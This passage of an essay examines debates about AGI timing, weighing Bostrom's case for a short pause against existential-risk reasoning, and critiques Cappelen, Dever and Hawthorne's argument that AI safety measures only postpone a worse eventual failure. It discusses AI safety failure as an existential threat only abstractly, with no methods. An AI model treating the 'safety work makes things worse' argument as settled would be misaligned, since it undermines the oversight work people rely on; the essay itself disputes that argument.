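Bostrom thinks a delay in launching AGI, usually of less than ten years, can be worthwhile if safety research is making progress. He expects that research to progress fastest when researchers can study the finished system, so in many cases he favours reaching AGI quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before using it widely. A pause would also be hardest to keep at that point, because a rival might be only months behind.

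The argument considers only the interests of people now alive. Bostrom acknowledges this in an introduction to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he says he had also planned to analyse the timing that would minimise existential risk. The best timing can be very different under the two aims. Suppose that a launch today has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and that safety research cuts this risk by a tenth each year. A person with 40 years to live has about a 2.5% chance of dying in any one year, which roughly cancels out the first year's gain in safety, so they have little reason to wait. Someone who cares only about whether humanity survives would instead weigh the gain in safety against the risk of some other existential catastrophe during the delay. If that risk is 0.1% a year, the best delay is nearly 30 years.

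The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A patient chooses the operation, but a few companies or governments would decide for everyone whether and when to launch AGI. People would also make different choices. Bostrom notes that the old and the sick have more to gain from an early launch than the young and healthy. But Häggström writes in *full speed ahead* that he is 58 and still finds it "abhorrent" to argue for speeding up AI in present circumstances.

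### Whether safety measures make the final failure worse

The strangest objection to safety work accepts that AI is an existential threat. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, ask the reader to imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher, so she would fall further, and it would be kinder to refuse. They argue that safety measures may do the same for AI:

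1. A serious failure of AI safety is certain to happen.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse things will be.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, but they think it is hard to escape. They argue against the obvious reply, that safety might improve faster than the danger grows and so prevent the failure. They say every safeguard depends on fallible people and equipment, and near-perfect safety takes great precision, which destruction does not need. Even if safety and danger were evenly matched on average, danger would sometimes get ahead.

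These are good reasons to expect a failure, but they do not make one certain. If the yearly risk starts at 0.1% and halves every decade, there is a 98% chance that no failure ever happens. The first premise assumes that the risk will not fall fast enough, and nobody knows whether that is true.

The argument also covers only the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a terrorist who plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city. If the village is saved, the first successful attack will be a bigger one, but saving it is still clearly right. They respond that the later attacks may not be certain, and that losing the village might lead the town to protect itself. So an early disaster is useful only if people learn from it or stop. If they carry on as before, allowing the early disaster just adds a small disaster to the large one. After the break-ins of 2026, AI companies tightened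 their tests and postponed some training, but they did not stop building more powerful models.

The argument also doesn't count against every way of reducing the risk. Unlike chalk, which helps the climber go higher, a ban would keep her near the ground. Cappelen and colleagues themselves list bans on some kinds of AI research and restrictions on hardware among the policies that might follow if they are right.
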